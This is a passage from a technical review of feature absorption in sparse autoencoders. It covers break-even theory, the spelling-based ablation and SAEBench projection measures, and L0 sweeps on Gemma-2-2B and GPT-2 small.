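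The caption of the accompanying plot gives $k = 12$ instead of $k = 2$, which is probably a mistake. With $k = 12$, a separate latent could be active for each of the 12 features, so absorption could not improve the reconstruction. The experiment used only one value of $k$, so it shows that absorption can occur without an L1 penalty but not that it increases as $k$ falls.

### Does absorption stop at the true L0?

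If the budget covers every active feature, freeing a latent does not improve reconstruction. The ideal and absorbed codes then reconstruct equally well when the hierarchy is strict and feature strengths are fixed, and the ideal code does better if the strengths vary at all. By this calculation, the pressure to absorb should disappear once a BatchTopK autoencoder's budget reaches the true L0. Plain TopK needs a larger budget because it gives every input the same number of latents, and some inputs contain more features than average.

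An autoencoder with a sparsity penalty has no such safe L0, because $\lambda$ is positive at every L0. For example, the four-feature L1 autoencoder fell below the true L0 only because of absorption.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same in a larger hierarchy. They arranged features in a tree, where each feature below the root could appear only if its parent did, and gave each feature its own direction in 20 dimensions. They then trained a standard ReLU autoencoder with as many latents as features. In the family of features they plot, the parent's latent was inactive when one of its children was active. The columns for the children also closely resembled the parent's direction, as expected under absorption.

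For BatchTopK, the evidence about absorption at the true L0 is inconclusive. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an autoencoder given the true L0 recovered every feature, whereas a lower L0 made it mix features together. Those features were correlated but didn't form strict hierarchies, so the result is weak evidence about absorption.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) got a worse result with hierarchical data in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. Their features formed a tree in which features on the same level could overlap, while features on different levels were at right angles. None of the existing kinds of autoencoder they tested represented the hierarchy faithfully, including those trained with a hierarchical objective. One of their measures was unwanted similarity between the columns of latents on different levels. Absorption would cause this similarity because it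 adds the parent's direction to the child's column, but other kinds of mixing would cause it too. The overlap within levels also makes this data harder than the simple case in the calculation. The result is therefore not a clean test of whether absorption stops at the true L0.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used a much larger artificial dataset with a true L0 of 34. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and 10,880 of those features belong to hierarchies. They trained five types of autoencoder, each with 4,096 latents, at L0 values from 15 to 45, which covers both sides of the true L0. They then matched each latent to the feature nearest its decoder column and checked how well the latent's firing tracked that feature.

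As L0 increased, recall rose and precision fell. The rise in recall is consistent with the break-even calculation, since absorption makes latents miss true cases. But recall would also rise if the latents fired more often, and the fall in precision suggests that this was partly why. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.88 out of 1. Linear probes trained on the same activations averaged 0.974, so the activations contained the information but the autoencoders failed to isolate it. No autoencoder came close to a perfect score at any L0, including those above 34.

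These errors don't show that absorption persists above the true L0, because the autoencoders had only a quarter as many latents as features. They had to leave out most features or mix them, however many latents could fire at once. The dataset also scales each child feature's strength with its parent's. This makes their ratio steadier, which should encourage absorption because one latent can then reproduce the pair with less error.

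The results of a wide penalty sweep in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) seem at first to contradict the argument. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, arranged in 128 possible parent–child pairs. Plascencia varied the L1 penalty, the number of latents and the share of pairs that formed strict hierarchies. A latent counted as a merge if its column was close to a weighted sum of two features but not to either one alone. Full absorption would produce such a column, but mild partial absorption would not.

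None of the 200 autoencoders in the main experiment contained a merge, even when every pair was a strict hierarchy. A second experiment used a faster training method to cover every combination of settings, and none of its 3,300 autoencoders contained a merge either. But none recovered the full set of features. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, and most features had no latent that closely matched them.

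For each penalty, the table gives averages over 20 autoencoders with 256 latents. Half the pairs were hierarchies, and the true L0 was about 6. The last column is the median, over features, of the cosine between each feature and its closest latent, where 1 is a perfect match.

| L1 penalty | Active latents per input | Median match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 80 | 0.47 |
| 0.0003 | 75 | 0.51 |
| 0.001 | 78 | 0.57 |
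| 0.003 | 115 | 0.73 |
| 0.01 | 122 | 0.58 |

Every L0 in this sweep is at least 12 times the true value, so the sweep never reached the low L0 at which the break-even argument predicts more absorption. The two strongest penalties gave the highest L0, not the lowest. An L1 penalty can shrink latent values without making them zero, and L0 here counts any value above 10⁻⁸. The break-even argument also assumes that the autoencoder has already found separate latents for the parent and child, which seldom happened here.

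Plascencia contrasts these results with a proof for two nested features, in which the best possible dictionary does merge them. One of its columns points along the parent and the other along the sum of parent and child, as in full absorption. The proof has no encoder and covers only the lowest possible loss, whereas real training involves finding a good solution with a simple encoder and many more features. Calculating which code has the lowest loss therefore shows which way the loss pushes training, but not whether training reaches that code.

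### A threshold for the collapse of children into a parent

Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" for a different event, in which the child features lose their separate latents and only the shared parent direction remains. They derive a break-even point for this event.

Their model gives each child $i$ the direction $u_i = v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is shared by all the children, $r_i$ is unique to child $i$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the unique part. The vectors $v$ and all the $r_i$ are orthogonal unit vectors. If $k$ children are active at once, the activation is $kv + \alpha \sum r_i$, summed over the active children. This $k$ is not the budget of a TopK autoencoder.

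With an L0 penalty, a code with one latent per child makes no error and costs $\lambda k$. A code with only a parent latent costs $\lambda$, but it loses all the unique parts, which adds an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent-only code is cheaper when $\lambda k > \lambda + \alpha^2 k$. The boundary is therefore

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, the boundary is 0.5 for two active children, 0.375 for three and about 0.31 for five. It falls towards 0.25 as more children appear together, because a single parent latent replaces more child latents. With one active child there is no boundary, since the parent-only code saves no latents.

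As in the earlier calculation, a sparser code has the lower total loss once the penalty exceeds the error that code adds. But this collapse usually needs a much stronger penalty than absorption does. If the unique parts have strength 1, collapse always requires a penalty above 1, whereas the five pairs in the earlier example absorb at penalties from 0.01 to 0.25. A rising penalty could therefore leave gaps in many parents' latents long before it removed the children's latents. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish the two events, and state that their theorem doesn't predict the kind of missed firing that Chanin and colleagues describe.

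They tested the boundary on artificial data with 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha^2$. For each combination, they compared the costs of the two codes on 20,000 samples and found the penalty at which the parent-only code had the lower cost on at least half of the samples with two or more active children. The formula's largest error across the 30 cases was 5.3%. This is a weak test because the comparison uses the same two costs as the formula. It mainly confirms that the most common number of active children can stand in for the full range.

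In a harder test, with real TopK autoencoders trained on this kind of data, the switch came within one step of the predicted budget in 12 of 16 cases. The four misses were all in the largest families, with 16 children, where the autoencoders kept a parent latent alongside latents for the unique parts. The formula compares only two pure strategies, so it doesn't cover this mixture.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in Pythia-160m, a small language model, using families of nouns from the WordNet dictionary. They measured how much more closely the decoder columns matched a family's parent direction than its children's directions. Families with a lower predicted boundary had a larger gap, as expected. The correlation was −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11 on families set aside for testing, after controlling for family size. Random groups of nouns did not reproduce these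 correlations.

However, they chose this measure after their preregistered measure failed. The preregistered measure was the share of a family's words for which the same latent fired most strongly. Its correlation with the predicted boundary was +0.41, but the theory required a negative correlation. The language-model tests also compared families within autoencoders that had a fixed budget (32 latents for the layer 6 autoencoder in the original test), so they don't show whether lowering L0 makes more families collapse.

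## How is absorption measured?

In artificial data, researchers choose the features, so they can check directly whether a parent feature's latent ever fails to fire when the feature is present. In a language model, they need a concept whose true cases they can label without using the autoencoder, a direction that represents the concept in the activations, and a way to tell absorption from other reasons a latent fails to fire. Most published measurements use a single task, naming the first letter of a word.

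### Why spelling is the standard test

The labels for this task require no human judgment, because a language model's vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens and each token's spelling shows its first letter. For a concept such as deception, people would have to judge every case and would sometimes disagree.

Spelling also provides strict hierarchies, because a token's identity determines its first letter. The language model must also represent that letter, because otherwise a latent that doesn't fire on it isn't making an error. Chanin and colleagues checked this for Gemma-2-2B, the model they used most. It named first letters accurately for tokens of every length, although it spelled out whole tokens less accurately as they got longer.

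A method that needed no labels would allow tests on many more concepts. The online post *looking for feature absorption automatically* describes the theory behind one such method but reports that it doesn't work in practice.

### From a prompt to the main latents

The prompt contains a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ends with an unfinished one, such as "dog has the first letter:", which the model should complete with "D". D. Chanin and colleagues record the activation at the token "dog" rather than at the end of the prompt because they want to know how the model represents the word itself. They use tokens that contain only English letters, with or without a leading space, and keep 20% of them for testing.

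For each letter, they train a linear probe on these activations by logistic regression. The probe's weights give a direction, and an activation's dot product with that direction indicates how strongly it represents the letter. The probe also shows which tokens a latent could reasonably be expected to detect. If the probe can't find "starts with S" in an activation, the measure doesn't count the autoencoder's failure to detect it as absorption.

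Chanin and colleagues next find the main latents, the ones that appear to track the letter. They use k-sparse probing, which trains a classifier on only $k$ latents. To choose the $k$ latents, they first train a probe on all the latents with an L1 penalty, which pushes most of its weights towards zero, and keep those with the largest weights. They then train an ordinary probe on those alone and record its F1 score.

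The search starts with one latent and adds another only if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. For the letter L in the layer 0 autoencoder described earlier, going from one latent to two raises F1 by about 0.08, because one latent covers lowercase words and the other uppercase words. Each further latent adds less than 0.01. For N, no addition raises F1 by as much as 0.01, so N has a single main latent. Without this rule, every uppercase word would count as a failure of the lowercase latent, and splitting would be mistaken for absorption. Chanin and colleagues found that any cutoff from 0.01 to 0.05 separates the two cases well.

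*Tree SAE* (2026), which introduces a new kind of autoencoder, still uses the same task and 0.03 rule. It also counts a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 is above 0.4. A minimum is useful because the search always returns a best latent, even when no latent tracks the letter.

### What happens on the token "short"

The example of "short" comes from a Gemma Scope autoencoder at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 looks like a good detector for "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. In a sample prompt, it fires on every S word except "short". The probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it, so the information is present in the activation. Latent 1085, a token-aligned latent for "short", fires on this token instead.

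A latent's contribution along the probe direction is its activation multiplied by the cosine between its decoder column and that direction. For latent 1085 this cosine is 0.12, about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510, but latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly. Latent 6510 does not fire on "short", so the comparison is presumably with its strength on other S words. Latent 1085 therefore supplies roughly as much of "starts with S" as latent 6510 normally would.

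This shows that latent 1085 carries the letter's direction, but the language model may not use it. To test whether it does, Chanin and colleagues set one latent at a time to zero (ablation) and measured the change in the model's answer. They scored the answer as the model's logit for the correct letter minus its average logit for the other 25 letters. A logit is the raw number a model assigns to each possible next token. They also added back the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so that only the ablation could change the answer.

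Ablating latent 1085 lowered the score by more than 6, while the effect of ablating any other latent was well below 0.5. But latent 1085 represents the word "short" as well as its first letter, so the model might have been using the word's identity to find the answer. Chanin and colleagues tested this by ablating all of the latent's contribution except the small component along the probe direction, and found no significant effect. The model's answer therefore depended on that component, which the main latent should have supplied.

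### The ablation measure

Chanin and colleagues turned this case study into a measure that they could apply to hundreds of autoencoders. For each letter, it works as follows:

1. Find the main latents by k-sparse probing, using the 0.03 rule.
2. Collect the test tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
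3. For each of these tokens, estimate how much ablating each latent would lower the score. The estimate uses integrated gradients, a faster approximation that adds up the slope of the score as the latents rise from zero to their actual values.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's.
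5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number that the probe classified correctly.

Suppose the probe correctly identifies 1,000 tokens as starting with S, and the main latents don't activate on 80 of them. If 30 of the 80 meet both conditions in step 4, the absorption rate is 3%, even though the main latents miss 8% of the tokens. The other 50 misses could come from a poor detector or from absorption that the measure doesn't count.

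Chanin and colleagues chose both thresholds by inspecting examples. The cosine threshold mainly filters out latents that are clearly unrelated to the letter. Absorbing latents usually have cosines between 0.05 and 0.15, so almost any threshold above 0 and below 0.05 would work as well. The required lead of 1.0 selects cases where a single latent is clearly responsible. Chanin and colleagues expect any lead from 0.5 to 3.0 to work too. They also tried scoring the correct letter against the strongest wrong letter instead of the average one. This gave slightly higher absorption rates, but the curve of absorption against L0 had almost the same shape.

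The measure stops working after about layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. Around layer 18, attention heads, which move information between tokens, copy the first letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Changing the word's own activation after that has little effect on the answer, so the measure would make every latent appear unimportant. Chanin and colleagues think absorption continues in later layers even though their measure can't detect it.

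Even in earlier layers, the measure probably undercounts absorption. It requires every main latent to be completely inactive, so it misses partial absorption. It also misses cases where two or more latents share the parent's direction about equally, because none has a clear lead. Chanin and colleagues accepted these omissions because they wanted to establish beyond doubt that absorption occurs in real autoencoders.

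### The projection measure in SAEBench

The same paper outlined a less strict alternative, which Karvonen and colleagues developed into the absorption test in SAEBench. This test calculates how much each latent contributes along the probe direction instead of using ablation, so it works at any layer and doesn't require the model to answer a prompt correctly.

Let $p$ be the probe direction, scaled to length one. If latent $i$ has the value $z_i$ and the unit-length decoder column $d_i$, its contribution is

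$$c_i = z_i\,(d_i \cdot p)$$

The main latents come from the same search as before. Other latents with a positive contribution can count as absorbing latents. The absorption score for a token is the absorbing latents' share of the total:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} c_i}{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} c_i + \sum_{\text{main}} c_i}$$

This formula applies only if the probe classifies the token correctly and the main latents contribute less than the activation's dot product with $p$. If the main latents contribute at least that much, the score is 0. The autoencoder's overall score is the average over the test tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

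Karvonen and colleagues also provide settings that could make the test stricter, but the defaults leave most of them switched off:

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| F1 gain needed to add a main latent | 0.03 | Same rule as in the ablation measure |
| Largest $k$ in the search | 10 | At most ten main latents |
| Smallest share of the activation's projection that absorbing latents must supply | 0 | No minimum |
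| Smallest cosine between an absorbing latent and the probe | −1 | Excludes nothing |
| Largest number of absorbing latents | Width of the autoencoder | No limit |

Suppose an activation's dot product with the probe direction is 8, with the main latents contributing 2 and the absorbing latents contributing 6. The score is $6/(6+2) = 0.75$, so absorbing latents supply three quarters of the autoencoder's representation of the letter. SAEBench plots one minus the score so that higher is better on all its charts, and this token would appear there as 0.25.

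The two measures can give very different results for the same autoencoder. The table shows four invented tokens, each with a projection of 8.

| Main latents contribute | Other latents contribute | Projection score | Absorbed by the ablation measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 6 | 0.75 | No, because a main latent fires |
| 0 | 8, from one latent | 1 | Yes, if ablating it has a large enough effect |
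| 0 | 4 from each of two latents | 1 | No, if their effects are similar |

The projection score averages 0.69 over these tokens, while the ablation measure gives a rate of 0.25. Both are correct, but an absorption figure is hard to interpret unless its source states the measure used.

Researchers who use the benchmark now often give two figures. Mean absorption is the average fraction described above. Full absorption is the share of tokens on which all the main latents fall below an activation threshold while another latent supplies a substantial part of the letter. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports mean absorption of 66.1% and full absorption of 17.0% for a ReLU autoencoder trained on Mistral-7B, a larger language model. Full absorption matters more to someone who wants to use a latent as an on-off detector.

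The default settings could also make the projection measure overcount. Any latent outside the main group counts as absorbing if it points even slightly along the probe direction, and superposition makes slight overlaps unavoidable. Suppose the main latents contribute 7.5 out of 8, and 40 unrelated latents are also active. Twenty of them contribute 0.05 each and the other twenty contribute −0.05 each, so they cancel. The formula drops the negative contributions and keeps the positive ones, which sum to 1. The score is then $1/8.5$, or about 0.12, even though there is no absorption.

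This error should usually grow with the number of active latents, so it would tend to raise absorption scores at high L0. It is therefore unlikely to explain higher scores at low L0.

### Testing concepts other than spelling

A measure that works for first letters may not work as well for other concepts. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* extends the projection measure to ten families of concepts, including weekdays, countries, colours and animals, using words as they occur in ordinary text. These families are also hierarchies, since "Tuesday" implies "weekday". In BatchTopK autoencoders trained on GPT-2 small with a target L0 of 120, mean absorption was 25.3% for first letters and 55.2% for the ten families.

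This suggests that absorption isn't limited to spelling, but the higher figure is hard to interpret. If the model arranges weekdays in a circle, several latents might each cover part of the circle, and the measure could count some of them as absorbing latents even though no general "weekday" latent had lost any of its cases.

The family scores can also vary widely between training runs, so a single run could be misleading. For TopK autoencoders with the same settings, the average over three runs was 52.7%, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested the consistency of six other SAEBench measures and found two too unreliable to use. It left out absorption because that measure is meant to diagnose one specific fault, not to measure overall quality. The paper therefore doesn't estimate how much an absorption score changes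 when someone repeats the test on the same autoencoder.

*Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* (Jakub Dvořák, 2026) gives the clearest sign that the choice of measure matters. It applied both approaches to Gemma Scope autoencoders, testing for whether a token begins with a capital letter. Like the first letter, this is easy to read from the token itself.

Dvořák used a stricter form of the projection measure, counting only tokens on which one latent outside the main group clearly dominated the others. For capitalization, this happened on 12% of 130 tokens, compared with 3% when a random direction replaced the probe direction. The same test gave 53% for first letters. The ablation measure detected no absorption of capitalization in 727 candidate tokens for Gemma-2-2B or 273 for Gemma-2-9B.

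A rate of zero could mean that the ablation measure wasn't working, so Dvořák checked several possible causes. Gemma-2-9B identified capitalized words with 91% accuracy, so it could do the task. At the same layer and L0, the ablation measure gave a rate of 4.5% for first letters, so it could detect absorption there. Dvořák also made the first-letter prompts harder, until the model's accuracy on them fell to a similar level, about 90%, and the rate was still between 1.7% and 3.5%.

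These checks also showed that the ablation measure depends partly on how well the model performs the task. With the same autoencoder, the absorption rate measured by ablation rose from 1.1% to 3.0% as the model's accuracy at naming first letters rose from 53% to 97%, while the projection result stayed at about 60%. This could distort comparisons between language models, or between concepts that a model handles with different accuracy.

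Dvořák concludes that the projection measure over-reports absorption for capitalization. In Dvořák's explanation, the autoencoder spreads this very common feature over several latents, and one of them can have the largest projection even if the model doesn't rely on that latent. But the ablation measure requires one latent to have a clear lead, so it would also give zero if several latents had absorbed the feature together. The results don't show which measure is more accurate. They also don't directly test SAEBench's default score, which doesn't require a single dominant latent.

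There is little evidence for the disagreement. The projection result amounts to about 16 tokens, and its 95% confidence interval (7.7% to 19.1%) slightly overlaps the interval for the random direction (1.4% to 8.1%). Dvořák also tested words in all capitals and several common suffixes, but these had only 9 to 33 tokens each, too few to support a conclusion. The evidence is therefore one researcher's result on one property, in one family of language models and one type of autoencoder. Dvořák has published the code and a technical report, but no other group appears to have repeated the test.

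## How fast does absorption rise as L0 falls in language models?

The break-even calculation predicts that absorption rises as L0 falls, but not by how much. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, the rise is steep. In one sweep, first-letter absorption rose from 1% to 13% as L0 fell from 445 to 22, and in a larger sweep, average rates reached about 35%. In a sweep of GPT-2 small that used a different measure, absorption rose as L0 fell in some kinds of autoencoder but decreased in others.

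### The Gemma Scope sweep

Chanin and colleagues used the Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, with widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They studied more than 200 autoencoders, but the absorption results stop at layer 17, where the ablation measure stops working. For each layer and width, Gemma Scope includes several autoencoders with different L0 values, from around 20 to more than 400. They averaged each autoencoder's absorption rate over the letters of the alphabet.

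Sparser autoencoders had higher absorption rates. Shi and colleagues put the highest averages at about 0.35, which means that absorption alone stops a letter's main latents from firing on about a third of the tokens the probe recognises.

Wider autoencoders also had higher absorption rates. This fits the break-even argument, which assumes that the child already has its own latent. A narrow autoencoder may have no latent for "short" that could absorb "starts with S". Wider autoencoders have room for more word-specific latents, each of which can absorb a first-letter feature.

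Absorption rates showed no obvious pattern across the 18 layers. This matters because the plot of absorption against L0 pools all the layers, which could create a false trend if early layers had both lower L0 values and more absorption for some unrelated reason.

Absorption rates differed widely between letters, which the averages don't show, and the letters with the most absorption varied from one autoencoder to another. An average of 5% over 26 letters could mean 5% for every letter, or 65% for two letters and none for the rest. Someone relying on a particular latent would therefore need to test that latent. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in latents with high recall, so a higher L0 reduces absorption but doesn't eliminate it.

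### A replication at a single layer

Dvořák repeated the first-letter measurement at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using only autoencoders with about 16,000 latents. Holding the layer and width fixed makes the effect of L0 easier to see. The absorption rate was 0.010 at an L0 of 445 and 0.127 at an L0 of 22.

L0 therefore fell by a factor of 20 while absorption rose by a factor of almost 13. If the rise were steady on a logarithmic scale, each halving of L0 would multiply the absorption rate by about 1.8, and the rate would be around 3.5% at an L0 of 100. These figures are only interpolated between the two ends of the curve, but they give a sense of the slope over the range people commonly use.

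These figures probably come from the ablation measure, because they are close to that measure's other first-letter results in the same work, whereas the projection measure gave rates above 50%. They are also well below the highest rates in the larger sweep, which included wider autoencoders and 17 other layers.

Dvořák then ran the same test on the last letter of each word. The curve had the same shape, and absorption rates at medium and high L0 were higher than for first letters. The trend is therefore not limited to first letters, though both tests concern only spelling.

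There is less evidence from other language models. Chanin and colleagues trained L1 autoencoders on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They used the same penalty coefficient throughout, so L0 differed only because the models and layers differed. It ranged from 25 to 50 for Qwen and from 27 to 110 for Llama. These autoencoders can show whether absorption occurs in other models, but not how it changes with L0 at a given layer. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) infers the same trend from SAEBench's existing results rather than from a new sweep.

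### Why less absorption can come with a worse detector

Chanin and colleagues found that the autoencoder with the highest L0 was not the best at detecting first letters, so absorption is not the only problem. For each letter, they took the single latent whose encoder weights aligned most closely with the probe direction and measured its precision and recall in all 26 layers.

These latents had high precision and low recall at low L0, and low precision and high recall at high L0. Their F1 score was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25. No autoencoder matched the linear probe.

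Absorption and F1 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a text contains 1,000 words that begin with S and many other words, and the probe recognises all 1,000 S-words.

| | Low-L0 latent | High-L0 latent |
|---|---|---|
| S words it fires on | 700 | 950 |
| Other words it fires on | 50 | 950 |
| S words missed through absorption | 100 | 10 |
| Absorption rate | 10% | 1% |
| Precision | 0.93 | 0.50 |
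| Recall | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The second latent has a tenth of the absorption but is the worse detector, because half of its firings are wrong. The ablation measure counts only missed cases, so the absorption rate cannot exceed the share of cases that the main latents miss. A latent that fired on every word would miss no cases, so its absorption rate would be zero even though it would be useless as a detector.

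The best L0 also depends on the concept. For rare letters such as Z, F1 was highest at the lowest L0 available, while for other letters it was highest at an L0 of about 30 to 50. Chanin and colleagues therefore warn against inferring a single optimal L0 from the averages.

The best L0 also depends on the purpose. In another test, researchers tried to change the model's answer by setting the latent for the correct letter to zero and giving the latent for a different letter its usual value. In layers 0 to 9, this worked best at an L0 of 75 to 150, above the range that gave the best F1 in the early layers. It also worked better with the narrower autoencoders.

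### A matched sweep in GPT-2, with concepts other than letters

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* provides the clearest test of whether the trend extends beyond spelling. It trained four kinds of autoencoder on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, at target L0 values of 60, 120 and 240 and widths of 12,288, 24,576 and 49,152 latents. Each autoencoder was trained on 300 million tokens of the same web text, and most results are averages over three training runs.

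Three of the four designs (TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) give each latent a single direction. Matryoshka also trains nested sets of latents so that the smaller sets learn the most general features. The fourth design, the subspace autoencoder that the paper introduces, arranges its latents in groups of six and switches whole groups on or off. A group can therefore represent a concept that needs several dimensions, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle. At an L0 of 120, the subspace autoencoder activates 20 groups.

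The sweep used the full and mean absorption scores introduced earlier, with stricter settings than SAEBench's defaults. Both scores require absorbing latents to supply at least 40% of the activation's projection on the probe. For full absorption, a single latent must supply that share and have a cosine similarity with the probe of at least 0.025. Mean absorption allows up to three latents, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.1.

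The table gives the results for 24,576 latents. Each cell lists the percentages at L0 values of 60, 120 and 240, in that order. The concept families are the ten described earlier.

| Autoencoder | First letters, full | First letters, mean | Families, full | Families, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 22.0, 22.8, 17.8 | 11.6, 21.7, 23.1 | 27.1, 25.0, 20.6 | 49.2, 52.7, 54.3 |
| BatchTopK | 14.8, 21.4, 28.1 | 9.1, 25.3, 32.4 | 30.0, 29.6, 27.2 | 48.8, 55.2, 65.9 |
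| Matryoshka | 19.3, 35.0, 46.6 | 17.9, 37.5, 52.1 | 18.0, 25.2, 22.3 | 32.0, 46.4, 59.4 |
| Subspace | 16.3, 8.7, 7.8 | 10.7, 11.3, 21.5 | 0.8, 10.9, 0.8 | 5.5, 23.9, 45.7 |

Full absorption of first letters is the measure most comparable to the Gemma results, because it also requires the main latents to be inactive and a single other latent to take their place. In TopK autoencoders of all three widths, full absorption was lower at an L0 of 240 than at 60. It fell from 17.0% to 11.1% in the narrowest and from 25.5% to 16.0% in the widest. It fell more in the subspace autoencoder at every width.

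The slope is much shallower for the TopK autoencoders than for Gemma. Quadrupling L0 cut their full absorption by 19% to 37%, whereas the slope of Dvořák's curve implies a cut of about 70%. The two results come from different models, autoencoder types and measures, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

In BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders, by contrast, full absorption of first letters was higher at an L0 of 240 than at 60 for every width. In the widest BatchTopK autoencoders, it rose from 19.0% at an L0 of 60 to 33.6% at 240. These differences are several times the spread between training runs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

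Mean absorption contradicts the expected trend more broadly. For the three ordinary designs, it was higher at an L0 of 240 than at 60 at all three widths, for both first letters and concept families. The subspace autoencoder showed the same pattern for concept families, but for first letters its mean absorption was higher at 240 at one width and slightly lower at the other two.

Full absorption showed no clear trend on concept families. The TopK figure fell from 27.1% to 20.6%, but the standard deviation between runs was 8.8 points at an L0 of 60 and 14.4 at 120. The BatchTopK figure barely changed, and the other two rose and then fell. So there is still no good evidence that lowering L0 increases absorption of concepts other than letters.

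### Why the GPT-2 results might differ

One possible explanation is that some latents get worse at a high L0 for reasons unrelated to saving latents. In artificial data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an L0 above the true value made some latents mix features, though many others stayed correct. If a letter's main latents are poor, they will miss more cases, and a projection score can count those misses as absorption whenever another latent points along the probe.

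Another test in the GPT-2 paper gives this explanation some support. It measured how accurately up to six latents that detect a concept family, such as weekdays, could predict which member was present. The table shows the accuracy for autoencoders with 12,288 latents.

| Autoencoder | L0 of 30 | L0 of 60 | L0 of 120 | L0 of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 51.6% | 66.1% | 66.1% | 65.8% |
| BatchTopK | 48.5% | 56.0% | 63.0% | 46.1% |
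| Matryoshka | 52.7% | 59.9% | 57.7% | 35.4% |
| Subspace | 69.2% | 77.7% | 78.2% | 68.0% |

Accuracy fell most between an L0 of 120 and 240 in BatchTopK and Matryoshka, the two designs in which full absorption of first letters rose. At 240, BatchTopK had no usable latent for three of the ten families. TopK, in which full absorption fell, lost almost no accuracy. The subspace autoencoder didn't fit this pattern, since it lost ten points of accuracy while its full absorption of first letters kept falling.

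The cosine cutoffs could also distort the trend. Absorbing latents in Gemma usually have cosines between 0.05 and 0.15, so a cutoff of 0.1 may exclude many real cases from the mean score. This would explain how full absorption can exceed mean absorption, as it does for TopK at an L0 of 60. The cutoff could also exclude more cases at low L0 if a lower L0 makes each child absorb more parents. When a column combines a child with parents of equal strength, its cosine with each parent falls from 0.71 with one parent to 0.33 with eight.

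The ablation measure has the opposite weakness of missing cases in which several latents share the letter's direction. Such sharing may be more common when more latents are active, which could explain some of the fall in Gemma's absorption rate at high L0. Running both measures on the same autoencoders at several L0 values would show how much each affects the slope.

### What a sweep can show about the cause

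A sweep at one layer and width is a controlled experiment on the sparsity setting. The language model and the training text stay the same, and the linear probe doesn't depend on the autoencoder, so every autoencoder is tested on the same true cases. If absorption rises as L0 falls, the sparsity setting is very likely responsible. But the sweep doesn't show how, because the setting also changes other properties of the autoencoder.

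Chanin and colleagues found that letters split into more latents at low L0. Their precision and recall figures use a single latent for each letter, so a latent that detects only lowercase L has low recall even without absorption. Feature splitting therefore accounts for part of the fall in recall at low L0, and the size of that fall doesn't show how much absorption there is.

Feature splitting can be very sensitive to L0. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* tested TopK on artificial data in which each input contained four features and some features had up to 16 dimensions. When L0 fell from 64 to 32, the number of latents that accounted for most of a 16-dimensional feature rose from about 32 to 647. Four-dimensional features took about eight latents at both settings. In a language model, a similar jump could look like a sudden rise in absorption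 if the absorption measure treated only a few of those latents as main latents.

The ablation measure reduces this problem by identifying the main latents separately for each autoencoder, but the definition of a miss then also changes with L0. When a letter splits into more main latents, all of them must be inactive before a token can count as absorbed. This makes absorption harder to detect at low L0, so it would hide part of the trend instead of creating it.

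The search can also misclassify an absorbing latent as a main one, especially for rare letters. Suppose only 50 tokens begin with a letter, and its main latent fires on 40 of them and on no other tokens. A latent for one word might fire on four of the ten missed tokens, such as the word's capitalised and lowercase forms. Adding it raises recall from 0.80 to 0.88 and F1 from 0.89 to 0.94. The F1 gain exceeds the 0.03 needed to count as a main latent, so those four tokens would no longer count as misses. For a letter with 1,000 tokens, the same latent would barely change F1 and would still be classed as absorbing. This could account for some of the variation between letters.

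In toy experiments, researchers can isolate the cause by adding or removing the hierarchy while keeping everything else fixed. They can't do this with the spelling of English words, but a sweep over L0 could test a more specific prediction from the break-even condition. As L0 falls, the first pairs to be absorbed should be those in which the parent's strength varies least when the child is present. Averages over letters can't show this, so the test would need a record of which words each letter's latent misses at each L0 and how strong the letter's direction is on those words.

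## Could the damage at low L0 be the mixing of correlated features instead?

Some of the damage at low L0 probably does come from mixing correlated features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that a low L0 corrupts an autoencoder even when no feature implies another. When L0 is set below its true value, a latent takes on positive parts of features that tend to appear with its own feature and negative parts of features that tend to appear without it, which lowers the reconstruction error. This mixing could account for much of the general loss of quality at low L0, but it doesn't obviously explain why a "starts with S" latent would fail to fire on "short" in particular.

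### Experiments below the true L0

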